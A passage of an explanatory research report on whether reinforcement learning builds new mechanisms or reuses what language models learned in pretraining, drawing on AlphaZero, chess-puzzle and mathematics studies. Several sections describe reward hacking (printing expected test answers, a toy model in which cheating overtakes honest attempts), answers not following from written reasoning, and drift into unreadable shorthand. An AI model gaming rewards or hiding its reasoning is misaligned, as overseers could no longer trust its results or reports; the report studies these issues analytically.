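1. **Pretraining.** Models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token (unit of text) in human games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check.
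2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned from examples to write out possible continuations of a puzzle position before choosing a move. A pretrained model had proposed these continuations, and a program had arranged them as a tree. The reasoning contains no ordinary language.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models solved puzzles, with a reward of 1 if they found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For each puzzle, the algorithm samples a group of attempts and makes the better ones more likely.

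The researchers removed from the pretraining data every game that reached a position in the puzzle sets, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

They measured the final result as the share of puzzles a model solves on a single attempt, known as pass@1. Over the range they tested, a straight line describes it fairly well when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning:

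$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the moves of human games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the computation spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. If $f$ were 0.40 and $g$ were 0.05, a model would solve 40% of puzzles after the reference amount and 30% after a hundredth of it, because each tenfold increase in $C$ adds five percentage points.

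Pretraining affected both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, and it became stronger with more reinforcement learning. The slope $g$ also rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84), so models with more pretraining improved faster.

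Models with different amounts of pretraining ended up at different levels after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning reuses what the models learned from human games, because if it replaced that knowledge, they might be expected to end up at similar levels. But a better starting network could also help a model build new mechanisms, for example by finding more correct solutions to learn from. Most runs also stopped well before performance levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to estimate its ceiling, and pretraining loss predicted that ceiling too.

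Reinforcement learning still mattered. For the same 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation to spend on it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores on mathematics problems of a 1-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained on mathematical text and ordinary documents.

### Correct moves that started with a low probability

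Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only sharpens a language model, making its likely answers more likely. Shen and colleagues tested a precise version of this claim, in which every move's probability after reinforcement learning is a power of its earlier probability, rescaled so that the total is 1:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

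If four moves start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04 and $\alpha$ is 2, they end up at about 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.004. The order never changes, and the least likely move becomes rarer. The models became sharper on average, but the formula fitted the data only moderately well, and the best value of $\alpha$ varied widely between positions.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. Sharpening alone could not do this for a move that started outside the top three, because it keeps the moves in the same order. Reinforcement learning also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

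Shen and colleagues describe the lifted moves as "nearly absent" at the start, but this overstates how rare some of them were. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so random choice would give each about 3%. A move at 4% would turn up about once in 25 attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to find and reward it. The starting probabilities were also measured after fine-tuning, which may have made some moves rarer than in the pretrained model. The result rules out uniform sharpening, but it does not show that the model needed a new mechanism to find the moves.

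In their written continuations, the models considered more alternatives after reinforcement learning and proposed better moves for both sides, but they did not look further ahead. They still had trouble with continuations that needed more than five moves. The continuations are part of the models' output, so they are evidence about behaviour. Nobody has checked whether the network carries out a similar search in its activations, as Leela's network seems to.

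### Starting reinforcement learning early

If reinforcement learning reuses mechanisms learned in pretraining, it should help less when a model has had very little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20% of them from high-quality mathematical text, and saved checkpoints during pretraining. They then trained these checkpoints with reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

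After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, 8% of the total, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the single-attempt accuracy of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had never seen the worked solutions.

The early result depended on the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Before 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all. According to an earlier blog version, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best one. The blog post also compares a successful and an unsuccessful run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint. Their training rewards were nearly identical, but only one of the models did much better on new problems. The 18%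 therefore shows what can happen at that stage but is weak evidence of the typical result.

Harder problems exposed a limit. On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10%, according to the blog post, but it never caught up with fine-tuning on worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

| Change to pretraining | Effect on competition problems |
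|---|---|
| Four times as many parameters, same text | Higher scores before and after reinforcement learning, but no larger gain from it |
| Same size, 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning | Much larger gain from reinforcement learning, which now matched fine-tuning |

The second row is the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned from text. The same reinforcement learning was more effective when the model had been trained on more of the relevant text, but not when only the network was larger.

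Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the dispute about sharpening. A model might solve problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 10%. Its average success rate is then 30% on a single attempt, but its chance of solving each problem at least once in 32 attempts averages about 98%. If training raises A to 100% and lowers B to 0%, the single-attempt average rises to 50% and the 32-attempt average falls to 50%. Researchers call this kind of change sharpening.

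Reinforcement learning sharpened the models in this sense when it followed fine-tuning, but when it started directly from a base checkpoint, scores rose with both 1 and 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so it had little left to discover during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues' chess models were also fine-tuned first, and the larger ones gained little when they had 16 attempts per puzzle.

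Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left them essentially unchanged. This suggests that the mechanisms behind those other abilities still worked after reinforcement learning. But the model could have replaced its mechanisms for mathematics, since that would not necessarily affect the other benchmarks.

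Even the earliest checkpoint had a large head start over AlphaZero, which started from random weights. If the text was evenly mixed, the model had been trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics before reinforcement learning began.

### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Some fine-tuning only brings out, or elicits, what a base model can already do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures this by limiting how many parameters training may change. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A new skill could hardly fit in that few parameters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

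*Bits That Count* similarly uses the amount of generalisable information a model takes in during training as an indication of whether training elicited an ability or taught it. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models, fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. They contrast it with a study from the same year by Guo and colleagues, in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. This result suggests that post-training has trouble adding abilities that pretraining did not prepare the model to learn.

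The two results are compatible, because an ability can be learnable in one domain and very hard to learn in another. Neither study settles whether reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms or reuses existing ones. Eliciting an ability the model already has fits well with reuse, but an ability that takes a lot of training can also consist largely of existing mechanisms combined in a new way. For example, a chess model that learns to solve hard puzzles may still use the features for pieces and attacks that it learned in pretraining.

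### General language models that learn chess

Developers also train ordinary language models to reason about chess in words. In 2025, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using a chess network to score moves so that decent moves earned credit as well as the best one. This often worked better than rewarding only the best move, but all the models levelled off far below expert strength. The researchers attributed this to gaps in the chess knowledge the models gained in pretraining, which reinforcement learning alone might not be able to fill.

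In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of the publicly available model Qwen2.5 on chess data before reinforcement learning, to supply some of the chess knowledge it lacked. Their best model did better on several chess tests than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, though it played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning led the model to choose good moves more often and bad ones less often. It also reduced false statements about the board in the model's written reasoning, although the reward depended only on the answers.

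The final results again depended on the starting point. Models that had higher scores, referred to fewer illegal moves and reasoned better before reinforcement learning also scored higher afterwards. This evidence comes from a simple regression over a small number of training runs, all from the same base model.

The fine-tuning data strongly affected the written reasoning. Some models had learned to name the best move immediately, and others to write out the best line of play for several moves. After reinforcement learning, both groups reached similar strength. But according to a language model used as a judge, the models trained on single moves often gave good answers that did not follow from their written reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that these models may have settled on a move first and then written a justification. If so, reinforcement learning was improving a computation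 that the text does not describe, and a reader could learn little from the text about whether that computation existed before reinforcement learning.

### The scale of the experiments

All of these models are small compared with the ones that companies sell, and the amounts of reinforcement learning are modest:

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 150 million and 1 billion | Mixtures of mathematical text | Grade-school problems |
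| Shen and colleagues, chess | 20 to 680 million | Up to about 52 billion tokens of games | 62,300 puzzles, 1,000 to 5,000 steps |
| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | 1 billion | 10 to 200 billion tokens | 24,900 problems |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1 and 4 billion | 4 to 60 billion tokens | Until scores stopped improving |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | 7 billion | Existing Qwen2.5 model | 8,000 questions in each trial run |

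Shen and colleagues caution that the trends they found may change at larger scale, and that chess, unlike language, has a tiny vocabulary and exact answers. Bansal and colleagues say it is essential to repeat their experiments with models as large as those that leading companies train.

None of the studies in the table intervened on a network's activations or weights to find out which parts produced its outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Their results are about behaviour, and the direct evidence about mechanisms comes mainly from the work on dictionaries and character traits. The chess models would be good for combining the two, because Shen and colleagues have released them and researchers already know how to probe a network for checks, pins and future moves. They could find a mechanism in a pretrained model, then switch it off or restore its pretrained weights in the version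 trained with reinforcement learning.

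## Does the AlphaZero result carry over to language models?

Some researchers treat AlphaZero as a forecast for language models. AlphaGo began with human games, and its successors did without them and played better, so language models might also end up shedding what they learned from human text. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning from random weights can build rich internal structure.
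2. Language models will receive as much reinforcement learning as AlphaZero did, or more.
3. The conditions that made it work in board games also hold for the tasks that language models train on.
4. A network that already has working mechanisms will build new ones rather than adapt the old ones.

If all four are true, enough reinforcement learning should replace the mechanisms that a language model learned in pretraining. AlphaZero cannot show whether this would happen, because its network started from random weights and had no mechanisms to keep or replace.

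### What random weights can become

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce rich structure in a network. AlphaZero's network learned the textbook values of the chess pieces through self-play, and a Sokoban network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to extend a route and abandon it when blocked. However, each network learned a single closed game and had a design suited to that game.

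The best-known case for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended real problems with many ill-defined rewards, and they say this is why the field turned to human data. So reinforcement learning can build rich structure from scratch, but researchers have seen this only where someone could supply a game.

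### How much reinforcement learning language models receive

The published settings are enough for a rough estimate of the computation that went into AlphaZero's chess training. Each position passes through 40 convolutions. A convolution has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights and applies them at all 64 squares, so one position takes about 1.5 billion multiplications and as many additions. If an average game lasts 100 plies, then 44 million games with 800 simulations a move come to

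$$44{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 800 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

The 700,000 training steps add less than 1% to this. Nearly all the computation went into playing the games.

AlphaGo Zero needed more compute, because Go has a larger board and DeepMind used a deeper network. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* put its training compute at about 1,900 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so the total is about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. For comparison, OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

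| Training run | Operations | Multiple of AlphaZero's chess run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | about $10^{22}$ | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 16 |
| GPT-3, pretraining (2020) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining (2024) | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,800 |

Developers rarely publish how much of a model's total computation goes to reinforcement learning, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that post-training for its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for the model it started from. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much computation as pretraining. The companies with the strongest models in 2026 generally keep the split secret. Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown, since the best share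 in Shen and colleagues' small chess model rose with total computation.

Training runs for language models passed AlphaZero's in total operations some time ago. If each of DeepSeek's chips ran at a fifth of its peak speed, R1's post-training used about $10^{23}$ operations, ten times as many as AlphaZero's chess run. But R1 has 671 billion weights and AlphaZero's chess network has about 24 million, so AlphaZero's training used far more operations per weight.

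AlphaZero and language models also learn different amounts from the same computation. A language model may write 10,000 tokens in an attempt at a problem and receive a single right-or-wrong reward, which is at most one bit. AlphaZero receives a full set of search probabilities for every position, and the result of the game. So the premise about quantity is true for raw computation but doubtful by other measures, and nobody knows which measure matters for replacing a mechanism.

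### What board games supply

AlphaZero's training depended on several conditions that board games meet almost automatically. Programming meets some of them, as does formal mathematics, where software checks every step of a proof. Open-ended work, such as giving medical advice or running a business, meets few.

| Condition | Chess | Programming and formal proof | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
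| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clear result | Always | Usually, though tests can miss errors | Rarely, and often late |
| Search that improves on the network | Yes | Sometimes | Hard to build |
| An opponent of equal strength | Always available | Someone must supply problems of the right difficulty | Same |
| Some reward for random behaviour | Yes | Almost never with a full vocabulary | Almost never |

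Exact rules let the search try a move, see the resulting position, and take the move back. A computer that runs a program gives similar feedback. Silver and Sutton present DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as an early example of learning from experience. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more while interacting with a proof checker. But AlphaProof did not learn from scratch, because it combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model.

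Nobody has exact rules for how a patient will respond to advice. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could instead learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. A health assistant, for example, might predict how a user's heart rate would change after it recommended a gym. A learned model is a reasonable substitute for exact rules, but it contains errors, and a search can favour a plan just because the model overestimates how well it would work.

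A clear result also protects AlphaZero against cheating, because it can get the reward for a win only by winning. A program that must pass a set of tests can instead recognise the tests and print the expected answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For tasks without checkable answers, Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, and users' feedback to adjust which signals count. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the agent's goals will match what people want.

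AlphaZero's network learned from the choices made by its search, which were usually better than the network's own. Common reinforcement learning methods for language models have no comparable source of better choices to learn from. They compare several complete attempts and make every token of the better ones more likely, much as AlphaGo's self-play in 2016 reinforced every move of a won game. In a successful 1,000-token solution, a decisive step therefore gets the same credit as a mistake that happened not to matter.

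Search is also harder to apply to text. In a position with 30 legal moves, 800 simulations are enough to try each move more than 25 times, but with 50,000 possible next tokens, they can try fewer than 2% of the tokens. A pretrained model solves most of this problem by ruling out nearly every token in advance, which a randomly initialized network can't do.

Self-play also matches the difficulty to the player's skill. Two equal players each win about half the decisive games, so the outcome is uncertain and therefore informative. Language models usually train on a fixed set of problems, many of which are too easy or too hard. In the update rule that the AI safety research group Geodesic uses to analyze reinforcement learning, each attempt's effect on the model depends on how far its reward is from the average for attempts at the same problem. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, or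 solves all 16, every difference is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. Developers can sort problems by difficulty, but somebody has to supply new ones as the model improves.

### What random behaviour earns

In simulations, roughly 15% of random chess games end in checkmate and the rest are draws. AlphaZero's first training data came from about 33,000 random games, so around 5,000 would have had a winner. At 30 positions a game, that is about 150,000 positions with a value target of +1 or −1, enough for the network to start learning that having more pieces helps.

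Suppose instead that a language model with random weights must produce one particular answer of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance of doing so at random is

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{10^{94}}$$

No feasible amount of computation will find such an answer by luck. Even if $10^{20}$ different wordings counted as correct, the chance of guessing one of them would still be 1 in $10^{74}$.

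Pretraining makes correct answers much more likely. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 writes a full 20-token answer correctly in $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of its attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reward. This reliance on pretraining for the first rewards is the most important difference between language models and AlphaZero. AlphaZero could start without human data because even random players reach a result under the rules of its games.

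The contrast is weaker for short answers. A random network would guess a single-token answer correctly about once in 50,000 attempts, and a multiple-choice answer once in four. It could earn rewards on such tasks, but it might only learn which answers are common, since the reward gives no information about how to work them out.

A smaller vocabulary also makes a random guess more likely to succeed. If a puzzle has ten symbols and its answer is five symbols long, a random guess succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. In 1.6 million attempts, there would be about 16 successes for the model to start learning from.

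### Pretraining with rewards instead of text

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) apply the progression from AlphaGo to AlphaZero directly to language models. They concede that reinforcement learning from scratch over the roughly 40,000 tokens of natural language is infeasible, so they propose starting with synthetic puzzles or logic games that have few symbols and gradually making them harder. They would then transfer the trained network to language by keeping its middle layers and adapting the layers that handle input and output.

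They argue against starting with text because most text records conclusions without the reasoning behind them, just as a record of a Go game gives the moves without the reasons. A model trained on "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer or pick up a shallow regularity. They hypothesise that this leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that small changes cannot improve, and that later reinforcement learning may not get it out.

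To test this in a game, Han and colleagues trained agents on a 9×9 Go board. One type learned from random weights. The other first imitated games by the top 100 players and then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The agent trained from scratch won every game against a pure imitator, which is unsurprising. Its results against the agents that had both stages depended on the penalty:

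| Penalty on the agent that started from human games | Games won by the agent trained from scratch | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (coefficient 0.1) | 66% | about 115 |
| Strong (coefficient 0.5) | 92% | about 425 |

Strengthening the penalty lowered the agent's rating by about 310 Elo points. The 115-point gap that remained with the weak penalty probably also came partly from the penalty, so the human start itself did little harm. This fits what happened with AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and ended up much closer in strength to AlphaGo Zero than to the version that beat Lee Sedol. Han and colleagues agree that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same policy. The experiment therefore shows that tying a network to its human starting point holds it back, but it is weak evidence that the starting point alone does.

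They reply that language models need the tie, because unconstrained reinforcement learning makes them produce gibberish that still scores well. That risk is serious when another network assigns the reward, but smaller when a program checks the final answer, because gibberish is rarely correct.

Their experiment with a language model used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen and multiple-choice questions about which vector is perpendicular to a given one.

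| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

Fine-tuning on bare answers taught the model to answer at once, and reinforcement learning did not restore the step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that a bad starting point can persist. However, the harm came from the extra fine-tuning rather than the pretraining, since every model in the table began with ordinary pretraining on text and the best one combined that pretraining with reinforcement learning.

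Han and colleagues also asked six language models from 2024 to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules supplied in the prompt. Most did badly. In a language with only eight commands, five of the models printed a two-letter word correctly at most 13% of the time. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, managed 64 to 71%, but it almost always failed to sort five elements. We can infer little about current models from these results, but they are some evidence against the idea that pretraining traps a model, because o1 started from text like the others and still transferred its skills best.

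### The bet on learning without human data

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, though they do not propose abandoning pretrained models. That experience can include interacting with people, as a dog's does. They object to human data because an agent that imitates people inherits their errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each of these explanations required testing ideas against the world.

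The history of science supports the need for experience but not the need to start from nothing. The scientists who replaced Newton's mechanics had first learned it, and they kept most of its mathematics. Much of that history is what this report calls modification.

Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further. He founded it in London after leaving DeepMind in late 2025, and it wants to create a "superlearner". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, and he wants an endlessly learning system that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, so they have a stake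 in the ambition they are describing.

Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established commercial product, and that Silver called the project his life's work. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (September 2026) reports six senior hires, including former DeepMind researchers. One is Wojciech Czarnecki, who helped run the capture-the-flag experiments. The funding and hires show that experts consider the approach worth trying, but they are not evidence that it works.

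The plan also has to account for the conditions that games supplied. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a designed environment with an early source of reward. Sutton seems to disagree with using a designed environment. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. The two argue that synthetic data is a big mistake because the world is far more complex than any simulator. In their view, an agent must keep correcting its approximations through real experience. Han and colleagues, by contrast, rely on synthetic tasks. So far, simulators offer rewards that a beginning agent can reach but don't cover the full range of real-world problems, while the real world has that range but lacks such early rewards.

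Huang and Lin hope such a system could rediscover language. It might invent a way to communicate, but the meanings of English words are conventions, like the Hanabi agents' private codes, so it would have to learn them from people.

If Ineffable succeeds, it will show that the conditions for learning from scratch can exist outside games. That would be a major result, but it would still leave open what reinforcement learning does to a network already trained on human text.

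### Why training might keep what it finds

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training will mostly adapt what pretraining built. Their argument concerns agency, roughly defined as having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. To predict stories and conversations, a language model has to learn how people of many kinds pursue goals. Post-training can reuse this ability by specifying one character's goals and knowledge, which changes the model much less than building a new kind of agent would.

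They also argue that current training tasks suit this reuse. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, and developers reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Finally, they expect deep learning to adapt existing mechanisms more readily than it builds new ones, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes.

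The comparison with evolution is an analogy, but a small calculation shows why gradient descent would behave in this way. Suppose that a mechanism's contribution to the correct answer is the product of two weights, $u$, which feeds it, and $v$, which passes on its result. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. Take a step of size 0.1:

| Mechanism | Weights before | Contribution before | Weights after | Contribution after |
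|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Barely present | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.011 and 0.011 | 0.000121 |

The same step adds 0.21 to the established mechanism and 0.000021 to the other, a 10,000-fold difference. If the established mechanism then solves the task, the pressure to change disappears and the other mechanism never develops.

In the same calculation, if the established mechanism can't improve further and the pressure continues, the weak one grows by 21% a step and reaches a contribution of 1 after about 48 steps. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example suggests that the head start delays a new mechanism without ruling it out. Whether the new mechanism develops depends on how much reward the old one fails to earn.

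### A toy model of starting points

Geodesic reaches a similar conclusion from a model of reinforcement learning with only three possible actions. Training adjusts a number $\theta_i$ for each action, and these numbers determine the probabilities $\pi_i$. If $r_i$ is the reward for action $i$ and $\bar r$ is the current average reward, each update is

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

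An action's update is therefore larger when the action is better than average and when it is already common. Suppose that actions A and B both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while the only other action earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so A's update is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's is 0.07. A becomes more common relative to B, so its next update is also larger than B's. Geodesic's researchers call this rich-get-richer dynamics and prove that, under exact gradients, the ratio of A to B keeps increasing. When training relies on a limited number of sampled attempts, early luck also matters, so two runs with the same starting point can settle on different actions.

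The reward depends only on what the model does, so it cannot favour a new mechanism over an inherited one if both produce equally good answers. Whichever is more common at the start will tend to dominate. Geodesic's researchers make the same point about motives. In their simulations, a model that solves tasks to help the user and one that solves them to collect reward look identical throughout training, although they would behave differently in new situations.

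The outcome changes if one option earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time, while cheating always gets the reward. If cheating is rare at the start, the model first learns to make honest attempts, then switches to cheating with enough further training. In this setup, training with exact gradients always ends up at the highest-reward action.

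The same arithmetic can describe an old and a new mechanism. Suppose a model uses its inherited mechanism, which earns 0.8, with probability 0.2, and a better one, which earns 1, with probability 0.01. Its other attempts fail. The average reward is 0.17, so the updates are 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.17) = 0.126 and 0.01 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.0083, about 15 times larger for the old mechanism. Once the model uses the old mechanism almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and only the better mechanism still earns much more than the average. The better mechanism then starts to replace the old one, but very slowly while it is rare.

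Geodesic's researchers stress that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models give every action some probability from the start, which is an important simplification. A mechanism that doesn't exist yet can't be sampled and rewarded, so it has to emerge from small changes that are each useful. The researchers also leave open how long a worse solution can dominate when there are many more than three options, and whether a different way of setting the probabilities could make that dominance permanent.

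### What could weaken reuse

The results of both the calculation and the toy model depend on how much more reward a model can earn than its inherited mechanisms already provide. There may be almost nothing left to gain on grade-school arithmetic, but there could be a great deal on problems that no person has solved. Silver and Sutton believe that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation and that more efficient ways of thinking "surely exist". If they are right, long training on hard problems would reward a model for departing from the reasoning it learned from text. However, they claim only that a self-learning system could "in principle" find such methods, not that training on present tasks will find them.

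Marks and colleagues identify two developments that could undermine their own case. The first is more post-training, which gives the network more opportunity to form new agency. The second is training in settings that human text hardly covers. Their examples are data from industrial sensors or genomes, and the direct control of equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Characters in novels don't control factories this way, so imitating one would be a poor way to earn the reward.

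They also mention that text about earlier AI systems enters the pretraining data of later ones, a complication that favours persistence. Each generation can start with a more detailed representation of what an AI system does. A role that looks unlike anything in human text today may be described in the pretraining data of a model trained a few years from now.

So far they have seen no sign of a change. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their impression is that their account predicted the behaviour of AI assistants as well as before. This judgement is informal and covers only behaviour. They also cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features mostly involved habits of an assistant, such as refusing requests, though even a small fraction of features could have important effects.

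Old mechanisms might also disappear through forgetting. A network can lose a skill while it trains on something else, even if nothing better has replaced it. Sutton believes this "catastrophic forgetting" is curable. It seems to have been mild in pretrained models so far, since Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores in other subjects unchanged. Much longer training on a narrow range of tasks would be a harder test.

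### Whether replacement is possible, likely or alien

Discussions of AlphaZero and language models tend to conflate three claims: that enough reinforcement learning would replace a language model's existing mechanisms with new ones, that the training developers actually run would do this, and that people would find the new mechanisms hard to recognise.

There are good reasons to think replacement is possible. Reinforcement learning can build mechanisms from random weights, and no known principle stops it from building them beside existing ones. Replacement is also hard to rule out, because it might happen only with more training than has been tested.

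The evidence that replacement is likely is much weaker. Replacement would need long training, tasks on which the inherited mechanisms fall short, and a series of small improvements leading to something better. These conditions may all hold in some domains but not in others. Formal mathematics is a plausible candidate, because a checker can reward a new method that no human judge would have appreciated. Ordinary conversation is a poor candidate, because people judge the answers and want ones that closely resemble what people write. A model could therefore replace its inherited mechanisms for proving theorems while keeping those it uses in conversation.

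Training could also modify mechanisms the model already has, a serious possibility that is easy to overlook when asking only whether mechanisms are old or new. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones but look and function very differently. Similarly, a language model could keep every mechanism it learned from text and, after enough training, use them in ways that a reader of the original text would not recognise.

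Replacing a language model's human-like character with something alien requires a further step. Marks and colleagues cite AlphaZero as proof that reinforcement learning can produce agency without any human examples. They conclude that this agency is "necessarily shoggoth-like", in contrast to agency that comes from a human-like character. People use the shoggoth, a tentacled monster, to represent a language model with inscrutable goals of its own behind a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues are right about where AlphaZero's agency came from, since it had no characters to imitate.

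A system that learns from scratch can still share some concepts with people. AlphaZero's network learned human chess concepts through self-play, and Kramnik recognised the order in which it learned them. This is consistent with Marks and colleagues, because a network can value a rook as people do without having anything like a human personality. AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations, so it provides hardly any evidence about what motives or character a broader agent would have if it learned from scratch.

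AlphaZero does suggest that the task matters as much as the starting point. When the game strongly favoured one answer, as with the value of a queen, self-play reached the same answer as humans. Separate runs settled on different answers when several were about equally good, as with the replies to the Ruy Lopez or the codes in Hanabi. If reinforcement learning replaced a language model's method of multiplication, the new method would probably still have to carry digits in some form. The model's written reasoning is much less constrained, because a private shorthand could lead to the right answer as well as English does.

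Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret. That risk doesn't depend on whether a model replaces the mechanisms it inherited from human data. A model could keep them and still drift into shorthand if the reward didn't favour readable text. Rewarding clear explanations could keep a model readable even if it replaced them.
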